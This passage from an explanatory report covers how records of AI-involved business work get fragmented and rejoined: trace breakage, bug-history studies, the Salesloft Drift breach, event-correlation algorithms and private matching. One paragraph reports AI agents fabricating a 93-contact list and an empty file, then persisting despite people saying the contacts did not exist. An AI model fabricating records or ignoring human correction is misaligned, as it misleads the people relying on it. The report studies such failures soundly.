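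The contract would not bind the chatbot company, which has an agreement with the supplier but not with the manufacturer. The supplier would have to get the right to these records in its own contract with the chatbot company, or save the chatbot's answer itself when the salesperson received it. Saving the answer is simpler, and the supplier would still have it if the chatbot company deleted its copy after 14 days.

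## What the gaps do to an account of AI-involved work

Without such a contract, the manufacturer has to explain the wrong part from fragments A (the draft order and email), C (the approval and final order) and E (the warehouse scan). Even if all three are accurate, they can lead an investigator to a wrong account of what happened.

### Misreading the order for the wrong part

An investigator might stop looking too early, because the trace of the final order begins with the manager's click, not with the chatbot's suggestion. If the firm concludes that the manager chose badly, it will probably train its managers or add a second approver, but the supplier's salespeople will still pass on the chatbot's suggestions unchecked.

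AI agents can make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event together in mid-2025. One of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four spent days searching for the contacts while people repeatedly told them there were none. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, so that an agent could tell such a file from a real one.

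Blame also tends to fall on whoever left the most records. The manufacturer knows which account the manager used, when the page opened and when the click came. It has one email from the salesperson and nothing from the chatbot. The manager may deserve some of the blame, but nobody can weigh the manager's share against the salesperson's with so little evidence about the salesperson. Blaming the manager alone would therefore be unfair as well as incomplete. The agent's software records every tool call, so a hurried reader could also conclude that the agent chose the substitute, when people had already accepted it.

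A person's correction can disappear from the account. Suppose the engineer notices the different thread as soon as the box arrives, phones the supplier and has the right part sent by courier. The phone call leaves no span, and the traces show only an order that the manager approved and the supplier delivered. A report based on them would therefore count the order as a success for the agent. If the firm then cuts engineering jobs because the agent seems to work so well, it may lose the people who were correcting the agent's orders.

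Finally, software that counts traces will count this order as three jobs, because the order left three traces in the manufacturer's store. Suppose the manufacturer places 100 such orders and five bring the wrong part. If the fault shows up in only one trace for each bad order, the failure rate looks like 5 in 300, or 1.7 percent, instead of 5 percent. The times are also misleading, because an order that took 18 hours, mostly waiting for approval, appears as two jobs that took seconds.

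### How quickly a chain breaks up

A simple model shows how easily this happens. Suppose a job has 12 steps in a row, joined by 11 links, and each link survives with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chain is whole only if all 11 links survive, which has probability *p*¹¹. Each lost link adds one fragment, so the average number of fragments is 1 + 11(1 − *p*).

If a firm keeps nine links in ten (*p* = 0.9), the chain is whole 31 percent of the time and has 2.1 fragments on average. The table shows the results when some of the links are human handoffs. The probabilities are illustrative.

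| Links | Chain is whole | Average fragments |
|---|---|---|
| 11 software links at 0.9 | 31% | 2.1 |
| 10 software links at 0.9, one human handoff at 0.2 | 7% | 2.8 |
| 10 software links at 0.99, one human handoff at 0.2 | 18% | 1.9 |
| 8 software links at 0.9, three human handoffs at 0.2 | 0.3% | 4.2 |

Near-perfect software raises the share of unbroken chains from 7 percent to only 18 percent, and perfect software could raise it only to 20 percent, because the human handoff alone breaks four chains in five. Improving only that handoff, to 0.9, would bring the share back to 31 percent. The last row is closest to the story of the wrong part, where an email, a call and an approval all interrupt the trace.

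The percentages for whole chains hold only if links fail independently, and real links often fail together. One overloaded collector can lose several spans from the same trace, and one badly configured gateway can break every trace that passes through it. In the extreme case, all 11 links survive together nine times in ten and all fail together the rest of the time, so the chain is whole 90 percent of the time instead of 31 percent. The average is still 2.1 fragments per chain, because one chain in ten breaks into 12 fragments. A firm that wants to know how many of its chains are whole should therefore check complete chains, because it can't work that out from the survival rate of single links.

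### What the records of ten bugs left out

The model assumes that every step left a record and that only the links between steps can be lost. Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, found that records of ordinary office work have worse problems than lost links. They studied ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft, nine picked at random and one from customer support. They traced each bug backwards from the people who had last touched its record, interviewing 26 people in all.

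They wrote four versions of each bug's history, adding a new source of evidence each time. Adding up their counts for the ten bugs gives these totals:

| Evidence | Events found | Share of the final total |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic analysis of the bug record | 103 | 17% |
| Automatic analysis of emails and other stores as well | 315 | 51% |
| A person reading the evidence and working out the connections | 519 | 84% |
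| Interviews with the people involved | 617 | 100% |

Three complicated bugs account for 499 of the 617 events. For the other seven bugs, the bug records alone contained 56 of the 118 events, so the records of simple jobs were more complete but still missed about half the events.

The records were incomplete for all ten bugs and wrong or misleading for seven. Even when Aranda and Venolia used every electronic source they could find, including meeting requests and documents, the history lacked important details for nine of the ten. One team had resolved a bug before anyone created a record of it. Two other bugs stayed open long after the work was finished because somebody forgot to close them. One developer had copied hundreds of lines from the code of his old company, which Microsoft had bought, so he seemed to have written them very quickly.

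A survey of Microsoft staff supports the worry about blame. Respondents said that the "owner" named in the record of their latest bug was driving the work in only 34 percent of cases, and had nothing to do with it in 11 percent. In 10 percent of cases, the main people who had worked on the bug did not appear in the record. The description of what people had done to correct the bug was missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 35 percent of cases. Only 110 of the 1,500 people who received the survey answered it, so these percentages are rough.

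Reading more documents did not always improve the account. For one bug, the written evidence pointed to 15 participants, and the interviews cut the number to nine. Questions about why people had acted were the hardest to answer from records. During a period of daily meetings in which most bugs got a minute or less, a group decided not to fix one bug, and the researchers needed the participants to explain why.

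The interviews are also imperfect because people forget and justify themselves, although the researchers chose bugs that had closed within the previous two weeks. The study covered one company, long before AI agents. Agents now record their own steps more thoroughly than developers did, and a language model could do much of the reading that Aranda and Venolia did by hand. The resulting account would still omit conversations that nobody wrote down.

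### Looking for the cause in a log

*The secret life of bugs* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) says that one of the first things to check in any study of digital records is whether the researchers considered what the data did not capture. It is also useful to check whether software that searches an agent's log for the cause of a failure accounts for what the log did not capture.

Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describes a program of this kind for systems of several AI agents. It has no connection with Cursor's Agent Trace. It works in three steps:

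1. It builds a graph from the log, with links between successive actions by one agent, between sent and received messages, and between the step that produces some data and the step that uses it.
2. It starts at the step where the error appeared and follows the links backwards, collecting every earlier step within ten links.
3. It gives each of these steps a score and ranks them.

The score for a step *v* is a weighted sum:

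score(*v*) = 0.70 *F*(position) + 0.20 *F*(structure) + 0.05 *F*(content) + 0.03 *F*(flow) + 0.02 *F*(confidence)

Each *F* is an average of several measurements, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Position covers how early the step came and how far it was from the error. Structure covers the step's connections to other steps. The rest cover words such as "error" or "maybe", switches between agents, and how confident the agent claimed to be.

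Wang tested AgentTrace on 550 artificial failures from ten fields, including healthcare and financial trading. Each had a complete log of 8 to 15 steps with one planted fault. AgentTrace ranked the fault first in 94.9 percent of cases and in the top three in 98.4 percent. A 2023 version of GPT-4 found it in 68.5 percent. In 82 of its 173 mistakes, GPT-4 named the step where the error appeared rather than the step that caused it, so a search for the cause can stop too early even when the log is complete.

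Position alone reached 87.3 percent, partly because Wang planted 60 percent of the faults in the second or third step. Wang replies that early decisions do shape everything an agent system does later. AgentTrace still scored 92.7 percent when the fault came in the seventh step or later, but only about one case in ten had such a late fault.

The benchmark does not test missing links. Wang assumes accurate logging and notes that real systems may not provide it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why people fail to find the cause of an outcome: the record is in pieces, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out, or no single step was decisive because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. AgentTrace's results concern the second, picking out one decisive step from a complete record.

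If someone ran AgentTrace on fragment C, the chatbot's suggestion would not be among the candidates, so no ranking could include it. The program would still return a ranked list, probably with an early step such as the manager's click near the top. In the simple model, a cause six links before the error could be traced only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶), and better ranking could not raise that limit. Wang has published the scenarios and the code, so other researchers could delete links at random and measure how much accuracy drops.

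A different method might at least help an investigator notice that something is missing. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) break an agent's goal into separate requirements. At each step, their software checks whether the agent acted as if a requirement had been met, and whether the trace contains evidence that it had. One requirement for the manufacturer's order might be that the part fits. If the agent ordered the substitute and the trace contained no evidence of a fit, the software would report a mismatch, and the investigator would know what to ask the engineer. The mismatch would not show whether the engineer had checked the thread on the call or whether nobody had checked it. Vineis and colleagues assume that the trace contains enough information to reconstruct what the agent did.

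### Hundreds of firms with separate logs

In August 2025, attackers stole data from more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media. They got in through Drift, the software firm Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their own customers' details, and the attackers stole the tokens (digital keys) for those connections. The case is relevant here because each firm's logs covered only part of what had happened, although the theft did not result from anything the chatbot decided.

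Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reconstructed its part almost to the second. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, explored it over several days, and returned on 17 August to copy the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the copying job, so the company had to work from the remaining logs. It could not establish where the attackers got a token they had tried to use on 9 August.

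That failed attempt is the first event in Cloudflare's timeline, but the intrusion had begun in March. Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which found that the attackers had first entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. They later reached Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud, where they took the tokens. Cloudflare could not have learned this from its own logs. Salesloft cut the connections to Salesforce on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard about the incident three days later.

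Early accounts of the breach also understated its scope. On 26 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, repeated Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, they reported that the attackers had also used tokens for an email connection, and told every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as possibly stolen.

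The firms had no shared trace identifier. Larsen and colleagues instead published the internet addresses and program names that the attackers had used, and told firms to search their own logs for them and to ask Salesforce for the attackers' exact queries. Both addresses in Cloudflare's timeline are among those published, which connects the timeline's events to the wider theft. Some firms depended on their suppliers for an answer. When the security company Sophos published *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025), it was still waiting for one of its suppliers to confirm whether the breach had affected it.

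One campaign also produced many separate accounts. The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident* mentions three companies that published their own accounts on the same day. Google called the attackers UNC6395 and Cloudflare called them GRUB1, so a reader who matched reports by the attackers' name could have counted two groups.

### When the records may be secret

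People may be unable to say what an AI system did for reasons other than missing records. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Claude was part of the Pentagon's targeting platform.

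Amodei's statement does not explain why he didn't know. The Pentagon may have a complete record and be keeping it secret from Anthropic, it may have separate records that nobody has linked, or officers may have used Claude's output without recording how. An outsider cannot tell which of these is true, so the case is not clear evidence of a broken trace. Even a complete software log might show that Claude had summarised intelligence about a site without showing whether an officer relied on the summary. The lack of a public record is no reason to conclude that Claude contributed to the strike or that it did not.

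### Why routine successes suffer more

A serious incident at least gives people a reason to join the records by hand. Mandiant worked on the Drift breach from late August until 30 September, and Cloudflare brought in staff from its security, IT, legal and communications teams. When the right part arrives on time, nobody is assigned to find out which emails, calls and chatbots contributed to the order, so the records stay separate until each firm deletes them.

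Failures are hard to interpret when only failures are reconstructed. Suppose a manufacturer reconstructs ten failed orders and finds that a supplier's chatbot had suggested the part in eight of them. To judge whether the chatbots raise the risk of failure, the manufacturer would need to know how often they had also suggested the part in successful orders, which it never reconstructed. If they had done so in 800 of 1,000 successful orders, the rate would be the same, and the eight failures would not be evidence that the chatbots raise the risk.

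Hidden repairs also add up in routine work. One phone call to correct an order hardly matters, but a manufacturer whose engineers make 20 such calls a month is paying for work that the agent's success rate doesn't include. To decide whether the agent saves money, the manufacturer needs to know about those calls more than it needs a perfect account of one bad order.

The chains that people join by hand therefore overrepresent failures. Ticket links can have the opposite bias. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that severe bugs are less likely to be linked to code. A firm that learns from both kinds of record cannot assume that the biases cancel out.

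The manufacturer could reconstruct a random sample of 50 successful orders a month, rather than all of them, to see roughly how often chatbots and phone calls play a part. Someone would have to do this promptly, before the people involved forget and before the company with the shortest retention period deletes its logs.

### Testing whether people can reconstruct the work

Reid and colleagues propose a test that uses such a sample. An organisation periodically picks some completed workflows and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence the system used and where someone could have intervened. It then measures how accurate each reconstruction is, how long it took, how many handoffs the reviewer missed and how confident the reviewer was. The test is meant for systems that one organisation controls, and Reid and colleagues report no trial results.

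The measures are most useful together. A reviewer who saw only fragment C might decide in five minutes that the manager chose the substitute, and feel sure of it, but miss the email, the chatbot and the call. Another reviewer who also saw fragment A would notice that the part number had changed between the draft and the final order. They might take an hour and end up less confident, but they would know that they were missing part of what happened. A test that rewarded speed or confidence alone would favour the first reviewer.

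To score accuracy, the organisation needs to know what really happened. Reid and colleagues do not explain how it would find out, but for a related test of human approvers they suggest constructed cases, or past cases that someone has examined with enough time and resources. The manufacturer could have an observer follow 20 orders from start to finish and note every call and conversation. Reviewers would then receive only the stored records. People may follow the official procedure more closely when watched, so interviews soon after ordinary orders would be a useful second source.

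Shi and DiFranzo offer a broader set of questions, which they call an action-path diagnostic. It follows one consequential action through seven stages, from the permission for it to the means of challenging it. For the wrong part, the manufacturer's records would give these answers:

| Stage | Question | Answer from the manufacturer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and what did the permission cover? | The manager, for P-4471 |
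| Action | Which step had the consequence? | The order for P-4471-S |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the result? | Three fragments with an order number in common |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still have stopped it? | At the approval page, which showed the earlier draft |
| Validation | What independent evidence supported it? | None; the engineer gave an opinion on a call |
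| Recovery | Who can undo or repair the effect? | Not in the traces; it depends on the supplier's terms for returns |
| Contestation | Who can challenge the action, and who reviews the challenge? | Not in the traces |

Joining all five fragments would improve the third answer and perhaps the fifth, but would do little for the last two. Even if a trace shows exactly how the wrong part was ordered, a production worker may still have a stopped machine and nobody to complain to.

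Public descriptions of agent systems have the same imbalance. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other documents, of which 40 clearly described the tools an agent acts through and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, four an independent check, two a means of recovery and one a way to challenge what an agent had done. One researcher did the main coding. The systems may also have controls that the documents leave out, so the counts show what the public can find out, not how well firms are protected.

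The last stages become harder when an action crosses several systems. Shi and DiFranzo describe an agent that uses a company's internal applications through a web browser. One application may let people undo the agent's change, while another has already sent a message because of it. A colleague whose record changed may not know that an agent was involved. The shared action identifier that Shi and DiFranzo recommend would therefore have to work across all the systems, and the people affected would need to be notified. The colleague could then quote the identifier when asking for a correction, without access to the agent's trace.

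## Joining separate records after the event

The manufacturer can join its own three fragments without a trace identifier because all three contain order number 7731. Correlation usually starts with a number like this. Pegoraro, Uysal and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Uncertain Case Identifiers in Interaction Logs*, point out that business software generally needs the order or part number to work, whereas an email program may identify the recipient but not which piece of business the message concerns.

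### When an order number is not enough

Business numbers fail in ordinary ways:

| What happens | Example | Result of a search for 7731 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The supplier restarts its numbering every January | Finds last year's order as well |
| Splitting | The supplier sends 120 parts now and 80 later, under two delivery numbers | Misses both deliveries unless a record connects them to the order |
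| Merging | One monthly invoice covers 12 orders | Finds an invoice for a much larger sum, or nothing if the invoice doesn't list the orders |
| Typing error | A clerk enters 7713 | Misses the record, which may now belong to somebody else's order |

Storing the issuing firm and the year with each number prevents most confusion when numbers are reused. Splitting and merging require a table that links the numbers.

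A mistyped order number does more harm when it belongs to another order. If a firm has used 3,000 of the 10,000 possible four-digit numbers, a random wrong number has a 30 percent chance of matching a real order. A check digit catches most such mistakes. For example, the firm could multiply the digits of 7731 by 5, 4, 3 and 2, add the results to get 74, and append a 3 to bring the total to 77, a multiple of 11. If a clerk then typed 77133 instead of 77313, the total would be 75, which is not a multiple of 11, and the software would reject the number.

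Without a usable number, an investigator has to match records on other details and estimate how many unrelated records would match by chance. Suppose the supplier booked 2,000 orders in a month, of which one in 100 was for 200 pieces and one in 25 had a unit price of €1.80. On average, 0.8 unrelated orders would match on both, so a match would prove little. Also requiring the same date, which might fit one order in 20, lowers the average to 0.04. This calculation treats the details as independent, but repeat orders for the same part often have the same price and quantity, so the real number of false matches would be higher.

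### Matching software calls by their timing

*TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) addresses a harder problem, in which the records have no number in common. Suppose the supplier's ordering program handles each order by calling a stock program and then a price program. Monitoring software can record when each call starts and ends without any change to the programs. But when many orders overlap, these records don't show which order led to which stock call.

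TraceWeaver also needs the call graph, which lists the programs that each program calls and in what order. It can learn this by replaying requests one at a time on a test system and slowing down some calls to see which others wait for them. It then matches calls to orders as follows:

1. It lists the possible matches for each order. The stock call must start after the order arrives, the price call must start after the stock call ends, and both must end before the program answers the order.
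2. It divides the orders into small batches, if possible at points where orders on either side could not have led to the same call.
3. It estimates how long the program usually waits before making each call. The average wait is the average start time of the calls minus the average arrival time of the orders, whichever call belongs to which order. TraceWeaver begins by assuming that the waits follow a normal distribution.
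4. It scores each possible match by adding up the logarithms of the probability densities of its waits, so a match with typical waits scores highly.
5. It keeps the five best matches for each order and looks for the combination with the highest total score in which no two orders claim the same call.
6. It uses the chosen matches to improve its estimate of the waits, now allowing more complicated distributions, and repeats the scoring and selection.

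Some expected calls never happen, for instance because a program already has the answer in temporary storage. If the call graph predicts 1,000 stock calls and only 900 appear, TraceWeaver adds 100 placeholders that it can match to orders instead.

Ashok and colleagues tested TraceWeaver on demonstration applications with 6 to 14 services, using ordinary tracing to identify the correct traces. TraceWeaver reconstructed 93 percent of traces correctly, compared with 70 percent for the best alternative. They also tested it on the 15 most common call graphs in production data from Alibaba. That data contained only 0.5 percent of requests, and the long gaps between requests would have made matching very easy, so they moved the requests closer together while keeping each service's own delays. Accuracy in this test ranged from 80 to 99 percent.

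This is accurate enough for the uses Ashok and colleagues mainly had in mind, such as finding which service makes a group of requests slow, because a few wrong matches hardly change an average. But someone investigating order 7731 needs that particular match to be right. The method also assumes that every successful request gets a response and that a program responds only after the calls it made have finished. Neither assumption holds for email, because a salesperson may never reply, or may reply before checking the stock.

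### What later systems achieve

In *CrossTrace*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2025) still matched by delays but replaced the slow search for the best combination with one that settles the clearest matches first. They tested it on two services of a hotel-booking application, shifting the times of 10,000 separate requests to make them overlap. With 250 to 500 requests in progress at once, CrossTrace matched 98 percent correctly. With more than 1,000, it matched just over 90 percent in one service and 88 percent in the other. TraceWeaver was about as accurate but took 20 to 200 times as long.

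In about 60 percent of CrossTrace's mistakes, the correct match scored lower than the top candidate. A better search could not have fixed these, because the timing fit the wrong match better. Phan and colleagues conclude that their method is close to its maximum accuracy.

Other systems therefore add different evidence. DeepTrace also compares the contents of requests to find values that persist from one call to the next, and its documentation gives an accuracy of over 95 percent. *FlowScope* combines estimated delays for each method, or type of call, with rules about which methods can follow one another. It reports a 51 percent improvement in accuracy over existing systems, but this figure is relative, so it can't be compared with the others.

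Some of the newest systems avoid guessing where they can. *ChainScope* (Hong, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) has the operating system write a trace identifier into network packet headers, so the application needs no changes. In a web-server test with 100,000 requests, ChainScope reconstructed every trace it had sampled, while two rival systems reconstructed 90 and 21 percent. It did less well on an application that packs several requests into one message. With 5,000 simultaneous requests and no sampling, it lost about 19 percent of the chains between machines because the headers had too little room. CrossTrace also sends identifiers between services in packet headers and relies on timing only inside each service.

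### Two requests and two replies

Timing identifies people's replies much less reliably. Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends a supplier two requests, at 9:00 and 9:10, and replies arrive at 9:30 and 9:50. The salesperson wrote both replies as new emails, so the headers don't connect them to the requests. There are two ways to match them:

| Matching | Delay for the 9:00 request | Delay for the 9:10 request | Total |
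|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Crossed | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 70 minutes |

TraceWeaver's way of estimating the average delay also works here. On average, the requests left at 9:05 and the replies arrived at 9:40, so the average delay is 35 minutes. That figure is the same under either matching, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

Suppose first that delays are exponential, meaning that a reply is equally likely to arrive in the next minute however long the sender has already waited. The probability density of a delay *t* is λe^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate of replies. Multiplying the densities of the two delays gives λ²e^(−70λ) for both matchings, so they are equally likely. If five requests are waiting before the first reply arrives, there are already 120 possible matchings, all equally likely under exponential delays.

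A normal distribution gives a slight preference, because it penalises delays far from the average. The squares of the delays add up to 30² + 40² = 2,500 for the matching in order and 50² + 20² = 2,900 for the crossed one. Since both have the same total delay, the average cancels out. With a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the ratio of their likelihoods is

e^((2,900 − 2,500) / (2 × 20²)) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65

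The odds therefore favour the matching in order by about 1.65 to 1. If nothing else distinguishes the two, software that always chose it in such cases would be wrong 38 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the same four times would give odds of almost 3,000 to 1 in its favour. Programs' delays are often that regular relative to the gaps between requests, but people's rarely are.

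The preference can also reverse. People often reply quickly but occasionally take much longer, and a lognormal distribution describes such delays better than a normal one. With a median of 35 minutes and a standard deviation of the logarithms of 1.5, the crossed matching becomes slightly more likely, by 1.1 to 1. An investigator who relied on timing alone could therefore get a different answer by choosing a different distribution. A part number mentioned in either reply would be better evidence than any of these calculations.

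### Fitting events to a business process

Knowledge of how the work normally proceeds can narrow the choices. Researchers who study business processes call each piece of work a case, such as one order or one insurance claim, and the task of grouping unlabelled events into cases is called event-case correlation. Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling (2022), in *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization*, describe a method with three inputs:

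- a list of events with their times and details, but no case identifiers
- a model of the process, showing which activities can follow which
- rules about the details, such as "the requested amount stays the same throughout a case".

For the manufacturer, the model might be that the agent drafts an order, the supplier makes an offer, the manager approves and the agent places the order. The software first goes through the events in time order. Each draft opens a new case. An approval can join any open case that is waiting for one, and if there are several, the software picks the case that satisfies the most rules. If an event fits no open case, the software adds it to the case where it would break the fewest rules.

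The software then tries to improve this grouping by simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. It repeatedly reassigns some of the events and compares the new grouping with the old one. It looks first at how well the cases follow the process model, then at how many rules they satisfy, and finally at how consistent the duration of each activity is across cases. It keeps a better grouping, but sometimes accepts a worse one too, so that it doesn't get stuck on a solution that small changes can't improve. A "temperature" controls how readily it does this:

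τ = τ₀ / ln(1 + *s*)

Here τ₀ is the starting temperature and *s* is the current step number. The temperature falls as the search proceeds, and the software returns the best grouping it has found.

Bayomie and colleagues removed the case identifiers from four real logs, the largest with 21,861 cases and 714,198 events, and tried to restore them. Compared with an earlier version of the method that had no rules, adding rules about event details raised the share of cases restored exactly by about 28 percent on average, and by 46 percent in the largest log, which records loan applications. On simulated logs, that share fell by around 19 percent as the number of cases grew from 100 to 1,000. The largest log took 13 hours to process with ten rules.

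The conditions were favourable because the researchers derived the process models from the original logs, with the case identifiers still in place, and found the rules by inspecting those logs. An investigator whose records never had identifiers would have to get the models and rules from somewhere else, and might get them wrong. Bayomie and colleagues tested the effect of wrong rules by adding three incorrect rules to four correct ones, which lowered the exact-match measure by only about 5 percent.

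A grouping can also put events in the wrong cases and still give every case a plausible sequence of activities. A manager who checked only that every order had a draft, an approval and a delivery would not notice the error. Bayomie and colleagues explain their measures with a small example of nine events in three cases. Two groupings of these events contain exactly the same sequences of activities, so they score a perfect 1 for similarity of sequence. But no case has the same events in both groupings, so they score 0 for matching cases.

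The order for the wrong part would be especially hard to assign to the right case, because a rule that the part number must stay the same would count against joining the draft for P-4471 to the order for P-4471-S, although they belong together. The search is also biased towards cases that follow the normal process, so Huye's objection to filling gaps in a trace with typical behaviour applies here too.

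### Asking people whether the cases make sense

Often nobody has a correct grouping of the records to check results against. Pegoraro and colleagues had this problem with about 990,000 screen visits by 12,200 users of a German vehicle-sharing company's app. The data showed which user made each visit but not where one task ended and the next began. They trained a small neural network on simulated sequences of screens, used it to estimate how likely a task boundary was at each point, and split each user's history where that likelihood peaked.

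They then asked four experts from the company how customers used the app and compared the answers with the results. The experts estimated that an average task took 10, 12, 30 and 50 screens, but the software's cases averaged 4.8. A simple rule that started a new case after a five-minute pause gave an average of 6.7, which suggests that the experts had overestimated. The process diagrams the experts drew were broadly similar to the software's. The cases also showed many users going through a menu to find a booking they could have opened directly, which a developer had already noticed separately in the raw data.

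The study supports using the cases to improve the app, but it gives no error rate for individual boundaries. Pegoraro and colleagues found that the median task took 39.4 seconds on iPhones and 92.9 seconds on Android phones. They acknowledge that the splitting method might explain part of the difference, because the two versions of the app may record the same task as different sequences of screens. Experts can say whether a pattern is plausible, but they can't confirm from memory that a particular visit belonged to a particular booking.

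### Records that have no missing parent

Matching software can also create a false link for an event that never had a parent. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on an inspection of 1,088 calls on a large video platform that seemed to begin without a parent. Only 15.6 percent had lost their context. In 53.3 percent of cases, either no user's request had caused the call or engineers had separated it deliberately, as they might for routine maintenance. The rest had problems such as a wrong setting or a mislabelled caller. A program that assigned a parent to every call would have created false links for more than half of them.

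Dang and colleagues can test whether a suspicious call depends on a request by repeating the request on a running copy of the service and comparing the result with what the service does when idle. Nobody can repeat the salesperson's morning to find out whether an email offering P-4471-S was a reply to the manufacturer or an advertisement that the supplier sent to every customer that day. Any matching method therefore needs "no match" as a possible answer.

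### Letting a language model read the records

Language models can use evidence that numbers and timing leave out. A model could recognise that "the replacement we discussed" in an email refers to P-4471-S, or connect a bug report to a code change because both contain the same unusual spelling, as in the ZXing example. Backstitch applies AI to a related problem. Its agent works back through the source code from a call with no parent to find where the context was lost, then proposes a repair. Dang and colleagues followed 240 repaired calls into production, where the share with a break fell from 90.46 to 4.69 percent. The agent could misread the code, but the replay tests the repair.

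Emails and tickets offer no such test, so the error rate depends heavily on how many pairs the model has to judge. Suppose a firm has 1,000 emails and 1,000 orders, and each email belongs to one order. That makes a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. The table shows what would happen if the model recognised 95 percent of the correct pairs, with illustrative rates of false acceptance:

| Pairs the model judges | Wrong pairs it accepts | Correct links | False links | Share of links that are correct |
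|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| The 20 most similar orders for each email | 0.1% | 950 | 19 | 98% |
| The 20 most similar orders for each email | 2% | 950 | 380 | 71% |

Narrowing the list of possible orders first helps a lot, provided the right one stays on it. The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because the remaining orders all resemble the email and are easier to confuse. A firm can't work out its own error rate from a model's results on general tests. It needs people to check a sample of its own records, including emails that belong to no order.

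A model's explanation needs checking too. If the chatbot company's log is missing from the files, a model asked where the substitute came from may write a convincing but false account in which the engineer suggested it. These mistakes are easier to catch if the model must quote the words that support each link, because a person can then look for the quotation in the original record.

### Matching without showing the records

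The manufacturer and the supplier may want to know which orders appear in both firms' records without exchanging their full lists. Comparing hashes of the order numbers would not keep the lists private, because either firm could quickly hash all 10,000 possible four-digit numbers and use the results to read the other's list.

Private set intersection is a family of methods that avoids this. In one version, each firm chooses a secret number, *a* for the manufacturer and *b* for the supplier:

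1. The manufacturer turns each order number *x* into a large number H(*x*), raises it to the power *a* and sends the result to the supplier.
2. The supplier raises each value to the power *b* and returns it. It also sends its own order numbers, each as H(*y*)^*b*.
3. The manufacturer raises the supplier's values to the power *a* and looks for equal results.

Applying the powers in either sequence gives the same result, so (H(*x*)^*a*)^*b* equals (H(*y*)^*b*)^*a* whenever *x* and *y* are the same. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers. The manufacturer learns which of its orders the supplier also has, and how long the supplier's list is, but not the supplier's other order numbers.

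A dishonest manufacturer could still enter all 10,000 possible numbers and learn the whole list. The firms would need to limit the number of entries or have an independent auditor check that each entry was a real order. The method also requires exact matches, so it would miss the order that a clerk entered as 7713. Other methods encode each name's overlapping pairs of letters in a Bloom filter, so that similar names give similar patterns. These methods tolerate spelling mistakes, but someone who knows which names are common may be able to recognise those names from the most frequent patterns.

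The same approach might find the chatbot conversation in fragment B. The manufacturer has the text of its email, and the salesperson pasted that text into the chatbot. The manufacturer and the chatbot company could each list every run of eight consecutive words in their text and compare the lists by private set intersection. A few unusual runs in common would identify the conversation without showing the manufacturer anyone else's. The companies would first have to remove standard phrases such as legal notices, which would also match unrelated conversations. The comparison would fail if the salesperson had retyped the question or the chatbot company had deleted its log.

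### Marking a link as inferred

If software saves a probable match as an ordinary parent pointer, nobody can later tell the guess from a connection that a program recorded at the time. A wrong link can do more harm than a missing one, because a gap may prompt an investigator to ask questions, while a false link can mislead them into blaming someone who had nothing to do with the order.

Errors build up along a chain, as breaks do. If each of the four links needed to join the wrong-part story had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all four would be right only 66 percent of the time. A reader who saw one continuous trace would have no reason to suspect this.

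A span link with extra details is safer than a parent pointer. For the match between the email and the chatbot conversation, the record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link | Agent's email to the supplier → chatbot conversation |
| Status | Inferred |
| Method | Shared runs of eight words; matching program version 2.1 |
| Evidence | Nine runs in common; conversation began 25 minutes after the email |
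| Other candidates | One conversation with a single run in common |
| Score | 0.94 |
| Checked by | Nobody yet |

The version lets the manufacturer find and withdraw every link that a faulty matching program created. The other candidates show whether the choice was close. Helal and Awad (2020), in *Correlating Unlabeled Events at Runtime*, go further and let one event belong to several possible cases, each with a trust percentage. Their method relies on the typical duration of each activity, and they warn that human involvement makes these durations uncertain. A record of this kind could keep both matchings for the two replies, at 62 and 38 percent, instead of discarding the less likely one.

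A score of 0.94 means a 94 percent chance that a link is right only if someone has checked the scoring against known answers. Ashok and colleagues tested a simpler score, which measures how often a service's requests received their best-scoring match. Across services in the Alibaba data, its correlation with actual accuracy was 0.89. A firm can use this score to identify which services most need proper tracing, but not to judge whether a particular link is right.

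An inferred link also can't be evidence for the assumptions used to infer it. If the manufacturer matches replies to requests by assuming that the supplier answers in about 35 minutes, the matched records will show replies after about 35 minutes. Anyone measuring the supplier's actual response time has to leave those links out, which is possible only if they are marked as inferred.

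## Payments, medicines and food: references that firms already pass on

Investigators can infer fewer links if each firm passes on a common reference with the work. Banks, drug wholesalers and food distributors have reasons to keep records private, but rules already require many of them to pass on such a reference, or soon will.

### A reference for every payment

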